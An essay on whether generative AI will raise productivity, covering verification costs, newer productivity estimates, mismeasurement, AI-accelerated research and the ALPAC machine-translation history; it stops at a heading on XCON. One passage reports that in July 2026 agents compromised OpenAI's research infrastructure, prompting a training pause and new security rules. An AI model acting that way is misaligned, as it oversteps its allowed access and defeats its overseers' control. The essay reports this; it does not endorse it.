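The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that the need to check AI's output limits its gains, a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. A spreadsheet may contain bad data, but its arithmetic is reliable, and an article found online is the same as the one on a library shelf, so people could replace a slow method with a fast one. Generative AI produces the work itself, such as a legal argument or a piece of code, and its mistakes can look plausible. Whoever is accountable for the result has to check it, which requires the same expertise that the AI was supposed to replace.

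Frey calls the time spent checking AI output the verification tax. The net gain is the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent checking it. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to produce with AI. If checking it takes 30 minutes, AI saves a third of the original time, but if checking takes 50 minutes, it saves nothing.

Frey's main example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm whose emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court contained citations fabricated by AI. The opposing lawyers found the errors, which the firm's review had missed. Frey expects mistakes to become more expensive as AI agents move money, change code and file documents without waiting for approval. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later have too few experts to check the machines. Audit trails, professional standards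 and insurance rules could ease the problem, but they change more slowly than the models.

In Acemoglu's formula, checking reduces both the saving per task and the number of tasks worth giving to AI. An estimate by the AI company Anthropic suggests how much this might matter. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's analysts first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They lowered this to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks the model fails at and bottlenecks in the surrounding work. These adjustments removed between a third and three-fifths of the gain, but the lower estimates were still at least ten times Acemoglu's figure. One reason is that Anthropic does not deduct unprofitable tasks, reasoning that people who already use AI for a task must think it worthwhile.

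Some evidence suggests that human review can also do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 AI models or none. On analytical tasks, expert graders gave the best models' unaided work more than 6 points out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had, so those with the best models generally made the results worse. The tasks were short and mistakes carried no legal risk, so the experiment doesn't refute Frey's argument for law or medicine. But it suggests that where errors do little harm, firms could avoid much of the burden of review by checking less as models improve.

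### Large changes, new products and faster research

Critics correctly point out that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, whereas AI might cause large ones, but this doesn't necessarily make the estimates too low. If AI makes drafting contracts almost free, drafting becomes a tiny part of the cost of a deal, and improving it further is worth little while negotiations take as long as before. Similarly, as one industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and if customers don't buy much more, industries with slower productivity growth account for more of total spending.

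Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other in this way. In their middle scenario for 2030, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent and the exact solution gives 2.9 percent. The formula would instead understate the gain if businesses could easily replace other kinds of work with the tasks that AI made cheap. Economists' estimates of how easily businesses can do this vary widely.

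The omission of new products is a more serious problem. The formula multiplies a saving by an existing share of costs, and a product that does not exist yet has no share. Applied to the early steam engine, the formula would have included cheaper pumping in coal mines but not the railways. It also leaves out AI that speeds up research, which is why Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound.

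Acemoglu's defenders can reply that such effects take a long time. More than a century passed, for example, between the first steam pumps and the main railway lines. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in their extreme scenario, although their model omits some of the ways AI and research could speed each other up. The omissions therefore weaken a ten-year forecast less than they weaken any claim that AI's eventual effect will be small.

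### Recalculating with newer inputs

Acemoglu's estimates of savings come from trials of old models. According to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, the customer-service trial took place in 2020 and 2021 and the writing trial in 2022. Merali estimated in an earlier study of translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), that training the model in the writing trial took about ten times as much computation as training the one in the customer-service trial. The saving was also larger in the writing trial, though the tasks differed too.

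In Merali's 2025 experiment, AI raised workers' base earnings per minute by 81 percent. Since the base fee per task was fixed, this corresponds to a time saving of about 45 percent. He then projects further progress and calculates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. That result is too high, because he assumes that every exposed task is profitable and treats a 175 percent increase in output per hour as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. As Filippucci and colleagues explain, a 40 percent cut in time means 67 percent more output per hour, and the gap between the two measures widens as gains grow. A 175 percent increase in output per hour is a time saving of about 64 percent, which gives a productivity gain of about 7 percent.

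The results below come from the simple formula. Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 0.45 is a cost reduction of about 36 percent. Their second input is the share of the affected work that people actually do with AI.

| Source of the inputs | Calculation | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with Merali's measured saving | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.45 × 0.57 | 1.2% over ten years |
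| The same, with Aghion and Bunel's profitable share | 0.199 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.57 | 2.6% over ten years |
| Merali's projection, with the saving corrected | 0.199 × 1 × 0.64 × 0.57 | 7.3% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 | 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) × 0.60 | 0.25% to 0.4% so far |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.7% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 | 3.2% by 2030 |
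| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 | 14.4% by 2030 |

The mid-2026 result is the hardest to reconcile with Acemoglu's forecast. If it is right, AI has already delivered 40 to 60 percent of the gain he expected over ten years. But the inputs are uncertain. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, chose the 10 percent usage figure as a rough allowance because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work. They based their savings estimates on trials and leading firms, and ordinary businesses may save less.

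Even so, Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. The total would be only 0.66 percent in 2034 if the gain grew to no more than about two and a half times its mid-2026 level. For that to happen, the spread of AI would have to slow sharply, or something like Frey's verification tax would have to absorb much of the benefit. A gain of 1 to 3 percent over the decade seems easier to defend. It would add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, still less than the 0.46 points by which growth rose in the computer boom.

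## The view that the gains are unmeasured or cancelled out

Weak productivity figures alone do not show that AI's gains are small. People may already be better off than the figures indicate, because the statistics omit some of AI's benefits. Or one user's gain may be another's loss, so that the money and effort firms and workers spend on AI add little to total output.

### Free services and consumer surplus

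GDP values a product at its price, so it has never included consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she actually paid. The omission matters most for free products. A free chatbot that a user values at $50 a month adds $50 a month to her consumer surplus but nothing to household spending. If the company sells advertising, national accounts treat the ads as an input that other businesses buy, so household consumption still doesn't rise.

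A free service can lower measured output. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, give the example of tax software, which has reduced people's use of paid tax preparers. Suppose 1,000 people each pay a preparer $200 for two hours' work. They then switch to a free chatbot that does the job equally well but takes an hour of their own time, which they value at $30. Each gains $170.

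| | Before the switch | Just after | Once the preparers have new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Hours worked | 25,000 | 23,000 | 25,000 |
| Output per hour | $80.00 | $78.26 | $80.00 |
| Users' uncounted gain | $0 | $170,000 | $170,000 |

Output per hour falls at first because the lost work was worth $100 an hour, more than the town's average. The preparers bear the cost until they find equally productive work, paid for with the money their old clients saved. The town is then $170,000 better off, but the statistics show no change.

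Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure such gains directly. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that users would want $124.50 on average, but the median was about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. With 115 million users, the average implies a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026.

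People's answers to hypothetical offers may differ from what they would really accept. The $500 cap probably lowers the estimate, since 12 percent of users refused even that amount. But almost half of the users also used AI for work, and output statistics may already include some of the value of that use.

Market output also excludes the time people save on chores. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* (Schubert, 2026) describes a study of browsing on home computers by Schubert, Michael Blank and Miao Ben Zhang. ChatGPT users spent more time online overall, but no more on productive tasks such as job searches and travel booking. Households with extra time would normally spend some of it on those tasks, so the researchers infer that ChatGPT helped people finish them faster. Using a model, they estimate an efficiency gain of 76 to 176 percent. That range depends on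 assumptions about how people divide their time and how much ChatGPT improves leisure, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

### Missed improvements in quality

To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in a product, measured output is too low. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that the price of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance falls by about 94 percent a year. Official quality-adjusted price indexes rarely fall by as much as 20 to 30 percent a year, even for fast-changing products such as semiconductors. By Korinek and McKelvey's measure, a company that spends $100 on AI in each of two years gets about 16 times as much in the second year. If the price index fell by 25 percent instead, measured output would rise by only a third.

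GDP is not missing a sixteenfold increase, however. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring an equal gain in economic value. Most AI output is also an intermediate good, which businesses use to make other products. If a law firm buys AI, GDP includes the firm's services to its clients and does not count the AI separately. An error in the price of AI then mostly shifts measured growth between the software industry and law. The error does affect GDP when AI is a final product, such as a household subscription or an export. GDP also misses improvements in legal advice if the price index for legal services ignores them.

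Government offices and state schools usually charge no market price, so statisticians value their output largely by what it costs to produce. If an office of 100 clerks uses AI to answer 30 percent more letters, its wage bill stays the same, and so does its measured output. If it uses AI to answer the same number of letters with 80 clerks, its measured output falls. The headline US productivity series avoids this distortion only by excluding government.

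### The tests on the slowdown after 2004

Mismeasurement was a popular explanation for the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion, or 15 percent, higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. If mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown, the average American would have been receiving $8,400 a year in benefits that did not exist in 2004 and were not counted in GDP.

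Most of the estimates of the internet's value that Syverson collected were below $150 billion. The largest, based on valuing people's leisure time at the average after-tax wage, was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

Syverson also calculated that computer makers, telecommunications companies, software publishers and similar businesses would have had to raise output per worker by 363 percent in 11 years to produce the missing output. Durable-goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector of the 1995–2004 boom, raised it by 83 percent during those years. The slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or where technology industries made up more of the economy.

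His last test used the national accounts. If companies were paying staff to make products they gave away, measured income should exceed measured output, because the accounts would include the wages but not the products. Income did exceed output on average after 2004, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom. It also reflected high profits, while labour's share of income fell.

Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures to see whether the slowdown disappeared. They found large errors in the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, but the errors had been large before 2004 too. The United States also made more of its own computer equipment before 2004, so price errors had a bigger effect on its measured output. The corrections therefore add more to growth before 2004 than after, which makes the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse.

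Some economists argue that free online services mostly belong outside business output. A household combines an internet connection with its own time to produce something it enjoys, much as it does with a television or a football. Estimates that value this time put the gains at the equivalent of about 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth a year, well short of the slowdown of about 1.75 points. Another approach treats free content as payment for watching advertisements. This changes annual growth by less than 0.01 points, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of GDP.

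The two papers make a strong case, because mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the mismeasurement gets worse. Television was free to watch and statistics missed many product improvements long before 2004.

### Generative AI and the older tests

These tests compare unmeasured gains with a gap of nearly $3 trillion. They are less useful for judging generative AI, because the more relevant comparison now is with the modest gains that many economists expect.

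On the Stanford figures, the value of chatbots to American users rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or roughly 0.2 percent of GDP. A gain of that size would have explained very little of the slowdown after 2004, but it is about as large as the annual TFP gain of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points that Acemoglu's formula gives with newer inputs. Unmeasured gains to consumers could plausibly match the gains to business for now. They may not keep growing this fast, because the average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026 and the increase in those months came from new users.

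Byrne and colleagues' distinction between household and business output still applies, but their finding about computer prices may not apply to AI. Errors in those prices came to matter less partly because the United States made less of its own computer equipment, whereas American companies develop many of the leading AI models.

Korinek and McKelvey think mismeasurement could become much larger for AI than it was for semiconductors or the internet, because AI may not need human labour alongside it. They also say that standard accounts handle AI adequately today, while it is still a relatively small intermediate input. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to improve the statistics early, and gives little evidence that large gains have already gone unmeasured.

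### Contests for a fixed prize

Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that two of the most profitable uses of AI, online advertising and automated trading, had many features of a contest for a fixed prize, in which one person can do better only if someone else does worse. Advertisers compete for customers with limited budgets, and traders race to exploit the same price difference. Neither use is purely a contest, since an advertisement, for example, can also tell people about something they want.

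Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for a job that each values at $10,000 more than their next-best option. An AI tool that costs $100 makes an application twice as likely to succeed as one written without it.

| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Expected gain with AI, after its cost | Chance without AI | Expected gain without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 10% | $1,000 |
| One | 18.2% | $1,718 | 9.1% | $909 |
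| Nine | 10.5% | $953 | 5.3% | $526 |
| All ten | 10% | $900 | | |

The first applicant to use AI gains $718 by doing so, and the last still gains $374, because being the only one of the ten without AI would be worse. All ten therefore pay for the tool, and each ends up $100 worse off than if nobody had. The employer still fills one job and may have longer applications to read.

The outcome would be different if the tool also saved each applicant more than $100 worth of time. AI makes a contest more wasteful when people use the time they save to compete harder, for example by applying for five times as many jobs.

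This waste can raise GDP, because the applicants' $1,000 counts as household consumption. But when businesses buy AI to take customers from each other, it lowers productivity, because the people and computers that supply the AI add to the economy's inputs while final output stays the same.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this view. Productivity gaps between leading and average firms had widened, and a few very successful firms were gaining market share. They did not consider this evidence decisive, because unequal gains need not lead to wasteful competition, and the waste would have to be very large to cancel a noticeable benefit to the whole economy.

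### More papers for arXiv's moderators

A recent case from academic publishing shows how extra output can make work for others. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check what they submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then doubled again in two years, to 40,363, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets in one month. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its procedures.

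Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers, so good papers can wait days or weeks. AI thus saves some authors time but makes more work for moderators and delays other researchers. The moderators are unpaid, so their extra hours are also missing from productivity statistics.

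Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of research made public to the time moderators have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. The objection is fair, because a count of submissions doesn't measure how many of the additional papers are useful. arXiv's figures are good evidence that judging papers takes more work than it used to, but they don't show that this burden outweighs the value of the research. Academic jobs and readers' attention are limited, but a correct result can help other people no matter who publishes it.

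### How the data could distinguish these views from small gains

If official statistics are missing large gains from AI, direct counts of work done should show them, whereas if the gains are small, most careful measurements should show little. Government offices, for example, would handle more cases per employee at the same quality even though their official output had hardly changed. Surveys would also show users placing a growing value on AI. The unmeasured gains should be largest where people use AI most. Syverson looked for this kind of pattern across countries for earlier digital technology and did not find it.

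If firms use AI to take sales from each other, adopters would gain a lot, their rivals would lose and the total would change little. Suppose two firms each sell $50 million of similar products. One adopts AI and its sales rise to $55 million, while the other's fall to $45 million. The adopter now sells 22 percent more than its rival, but their combined sales are still $100 million. Studies that compare adopters with other firms can therefore overstate AI's contribution to the economy unless researchers also check the total for the whole market.

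## The view that generative AI will pay off faster

Optimists about generative AI expect productivity gains to come much sooner than they did with electric motors and computers. People already own the devices they need to use it, and they adopted it faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may do part of the reorganising that delayed gains from earlier technologies. AI also speeds up research, including research on AI.

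A shorter lag would matter even if the total gain stayed the same. A 3 percent rise in TFP adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if it takes ten years to arrive, but 1 point a year if it takes three, which would be hard to miss in national statistics.

### Adoption through phones and browsers

A manufacturer in 1900 needed motors, new machines and often a new building to get the full benefit of electricity. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500 in 1981. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a free website, and most of its users could reach it on a phone or computer they already had.

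The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey working-age Americans about generative AI and compare the results with older surveys on computers and the internet.

| Technology | Start of the count | Share of US adults using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's first PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 55% (August 2025) |

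The share for generative AI had been about 45 percent a year earlier. The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary, since programmers could already pay to use OpenAI's language models in 2020, but generative AI's lead over the personal computer is very large.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that such comparisons ignore how much people use each technology and how much a computer cost. People can try a chatbot in a minute, without the commitment of buying a PC. The low price speeds adoption but makes it a weaker sign of economic importance. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys, workers used generative AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours in August 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

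Easy access removes the delay while businesses acquire the machines, but not the longer one while they reorganise their work.

### Agents and the cost of reorganising

Optimists expect AI agents to speed up the reorganisation that new technology requires. When an insurer redesigns how it handles claims, for example, somebody has to connect the claims database to the payment system, convert old records and write new instructions for staff. An agent can do much of this work, whereas electric motors could not help factories redesign their floor plans.

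The potential saving is large because reorganisation usually costs much more than the technology. If a company budgets $1 million for software and $5 million for redesign and training, and agents take over half of the redesign and training at negligible cost, the total falls from $6 million to $3.5 million. The dip in the productivity J-curve would then be shallower.

The best evidence so far shows people changing how they work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6 percent used shared instructions for complex procedures. The share of individual users who gave an agent at least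 one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold.

These figures measure use, and output may have grown much less. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI text a month as in November 2025, but this does not show that the company's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI's staff are also unusually keen and skilled users, and the study was written by people who work for the company or were its paid contractors. A lawyer can change how she works without anyone's permission, but a company that reorganises must also decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, which jobs to change and which managers lose staff, and agents do little to speed up those decisions.

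### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

The other way generative AI could pay off faster is through research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by how long they raise productivity growth.

The light bulb made workplaces safer and easier to see in. Productivity growth rose while firms were installing bulbs, then returned to its old rate once everyone had them. If an invention of this kind raises output per hour by 10 percent and spreads evenly over ten years, it adds about 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth during that decade. After that, it adds no further growth, but output per hour stays 10 percent higher.

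The dynamo stands for general purpose technologies, which bring a series of gains, each about the size of the light bulb's. These gains overlap, so growth stays high for longer. The microscope stands for inventions that help people make discoveries. They lower the cost of research and can raise growth for as long as the cheaper research keeps yielding results.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. This is a reason to expect a large and lasting gain, but it is little help in predicting how soon the gain will start. A technology that was only a light bulb might even pay off soonest, because users would need to change little else. Baily and colleagues also warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies, and that generative AI may turn out no more important than earlier information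 technology.

The microscope is more relevant to timing, because faster research could bring forward the kind of later improvements that made electricity and computers so useful. Carollo and colleagues think AI already speeds up research. Their examples are protein science, AI research and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But a discovery raises measured output only after someone turns it into a product or a cheaper process, and a new drug still needs clinical trials. Discoveries in AI research can reach users much sooner, since a company can release a better model to its customers within weeks.

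### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to measure AI's effect on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power.

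OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", examined how unevenly agents perform. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

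Hours and tasks are inputs to research, but the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure the result, how fast the models improve. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

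EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that an index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of calculation gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

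The direction of this result is fairly convincing, because METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. The size is much less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier progress had also been comparatively slow, which makes the increase look larger. METR said it had no decisive evidence on how much AI contributed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

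Even a firm estimate would cover only how quickly models improve on tests with clear answers. The economy gains only as people use the better models, and Korinek and colleagues expect faster research to add little to labour productivity by 2030.

### The slowest step

The main objection to a fast payoff is that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share p of a job goes s times faster and the remainder doesn't change, then:

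speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a ten-hour job ten times faster, that half takes half an hour instead of five hours. The other half still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours and is done only 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
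|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI already does half of a job ten times as fast as before, making that half instant adds little to the overall speedup, while extending AI to 80 percent of the job roughly doubles it. Faster AI helps much more when it handles almost the entire job, which is why optimists put so much weight on agents that can finish long tasks alone.

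The formula assumes that every job needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. People can often do better by shifting their effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with him, applies this point to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, it would never have made sense to produce more than twice as much code. Kwa infers that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for instance by running an extra experiment where they would once have thought for longer. A standard production function that allows this gives:

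research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, then yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research. But progress also depends on computing power for experiments. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, which Kwa takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, 2.8 times the research labour gives about 1.8 times the overall progress.

The code may also be worth less than before. If AI takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, a researcher's output increases about 1.8 to 2.1 times under a more cautious version of Kwa's model. Some of the new code adds conveniences that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

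Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from overall progress to researchers' labour. She also works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study. She calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers' labour by four to nine times, and perhaps by about ten, since new ideas get harder to find. That is far above Kwa's estimate from July. AI may have improved a lot in four months, or it may have caused less of the doubling than METR thinks, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which. Both calculations imply that AI speeds up overall progress much less than it speeds up researchers' labour.

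METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. OpenAI is more cautious in its September report. It expects that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power will become a tighter limit.

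### Institutions as the bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were hugely important but took decades to spread. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, adopting them, and making the wider changes in organisations and laws that allow a technology to raise productivity. Research can speed up without accelerating the later stages, on which economic gains depend.

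They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from Epic, a medical-records company, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in development, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Problems like this emerge through careful use in real hospitals, which takes time however capable the software is. Makers of driverless cars similarly had to build up experience on real roads and could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

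Critics can reply that much of the economy faces fewer barriers to adopting AI than hospitals do. No regulator has to approve a chatbot that drafts sales letters, and many employees started using chatbots before their employers had a policy on them. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start, whereas textile mill owners in 1900 were reluctant to scrap working steam engines. If established firms adapt slowly, these newcomers may take their customers. This is probably the critics' best argument, but replacing established firms also takes years, because newcomers must raise money, win trust and grow.

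AI companies are the strongest case for a faster payoff, but even they have run into limits of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further security rules on its Astra model, and the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by another 59 percent within a week. The rules delayed the most advanced work, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

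Hospitals and courts have fewer ways around safety rules. Generative AI could therefore raise productivity within a few years in software and research but take decades to do so in medicine and law. The national effect would depend on how large the fast industries are. By Hulten's theorem, if industries that account for 5 percent of the economy's costs cut those costs in half, total factor productivity rises by about 2.5 percent, however quickly they do it.

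## Did AI pay its users between the 1950s and the 1990s?

Machine translation and expert systems are good tests of these views because enough time has passed to see how they turned out. Some users clearly gained. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) reportedly saved at least $25 million a year with one expert system. But most of the systems in the best follow-up study fell out of use within five years, and the US Air Force paid more for machine translation than outside translators charged.

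### Machine translation and its human competitors

American defence, intelligence and science agencies paid for about ten years of research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, before they asked the ALPAC committee for advice. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), describes the Air Force's translation service, where typists entered the Russian text, a computer turned it into rough English, and people who knew Russian edited the result.

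| Service | Price per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | |
| Air Force machine translation, edited | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Outside contractors | $33 | About 75 days for 8,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages |

Edited machine translation cost 10 percent less than the Air Force's own translators but two-thirds more than the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that hired specialists to translate part-time at home. It was also slower, mainly because documents had to wait for editing and production.

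The rough English badly needed editing. One program translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and the Air Force's program translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". When ALPAC asked translators to correct machine output, the work took as long as translating from scratch. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, notes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the translators' opinions were more mixed than the committee's summary suggested. Eight found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw little difference.

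The American Institutes for Research tested whether readers needed the editing by giving people the same Russian documents in human translation, raw machine output and edited machine output. The results below are relative to human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% lower | 13% lower |
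| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% lower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% lower | 23% lower |

In another experiment, the psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, had 18 Harvard students rate sentences from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). Three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. The students took about twice as long to read the machine versions.

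Raw output was cheap, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, so ALPAC worked out whether the low price made up for the slower reading. If N people read a document, their time costs $10 an hour, and each needs an extra 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, then:

saving per 1,000 words = 21.60 − 7.63 − (10 × 0.08 × N) = 13.97 − 0.80N

Raw machine translation therefore saved money on documents with up to 17 readers and lost money on the rest. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies of a translation. With 175 readers, the formula gives a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words, almost six times the price of the human translation. A translation office looking only at its own budget would still have seen a saving of 65 percent. This is an early case of what Frey calls the verification tax, which here took the form of extra time spent by readers.

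The break-even point depends heavily on the reading times used. ALPAC used Carroll's result, but the 21 percent slowdown from the other study raises break-even to between 65 and 85 readers. The committee also assumed that every copy had a reader, although it suspected elsewhere that the government was translating many papers nobody needed. Raw output might therefore have been worthwhile for a quick look at a paper of doubtful interest. For close reading, the loss of comprehension was a more serious objection than the cost.

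Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor, but he criticises the committee's narrow remit. The committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies for translation from Russian, at a time when international business was growing. He also thinks it was unfair to compare general-purpose systems, some of them experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built to translate a small set of chosen sentences. The report's best-known figure, $20 million spent on research, includes work that had little to do with translation, and he puts the true amount nearer $12–13 million.

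The research was a reasonable gamble even at the higher figure of $20 million. Federal agencies spent about $13 million a year on translation, so a system that halved the bill would have repaid the research in about three years. But better translation could not have raised national productivity much. ALPAC estimated that government and business together spent about $22 million a year on translation, which was roughly 0.003 percent of US output. Under the cost-share rule, free and perfect translation would have raised productivity by only about that percentage. The best objection to this productivity estimate is Hutchins's point about business, since cheap translation might have created new trade.

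Machine translation is poor evidence that gains come late because organisations adapt slowly. The electric motor worked well decades before factories made full use of it, but no change in office procedure would have made these translations good. The MIT researcher Victor Yngve told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the basic knowledge it required.

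### How XCON saved DEC money

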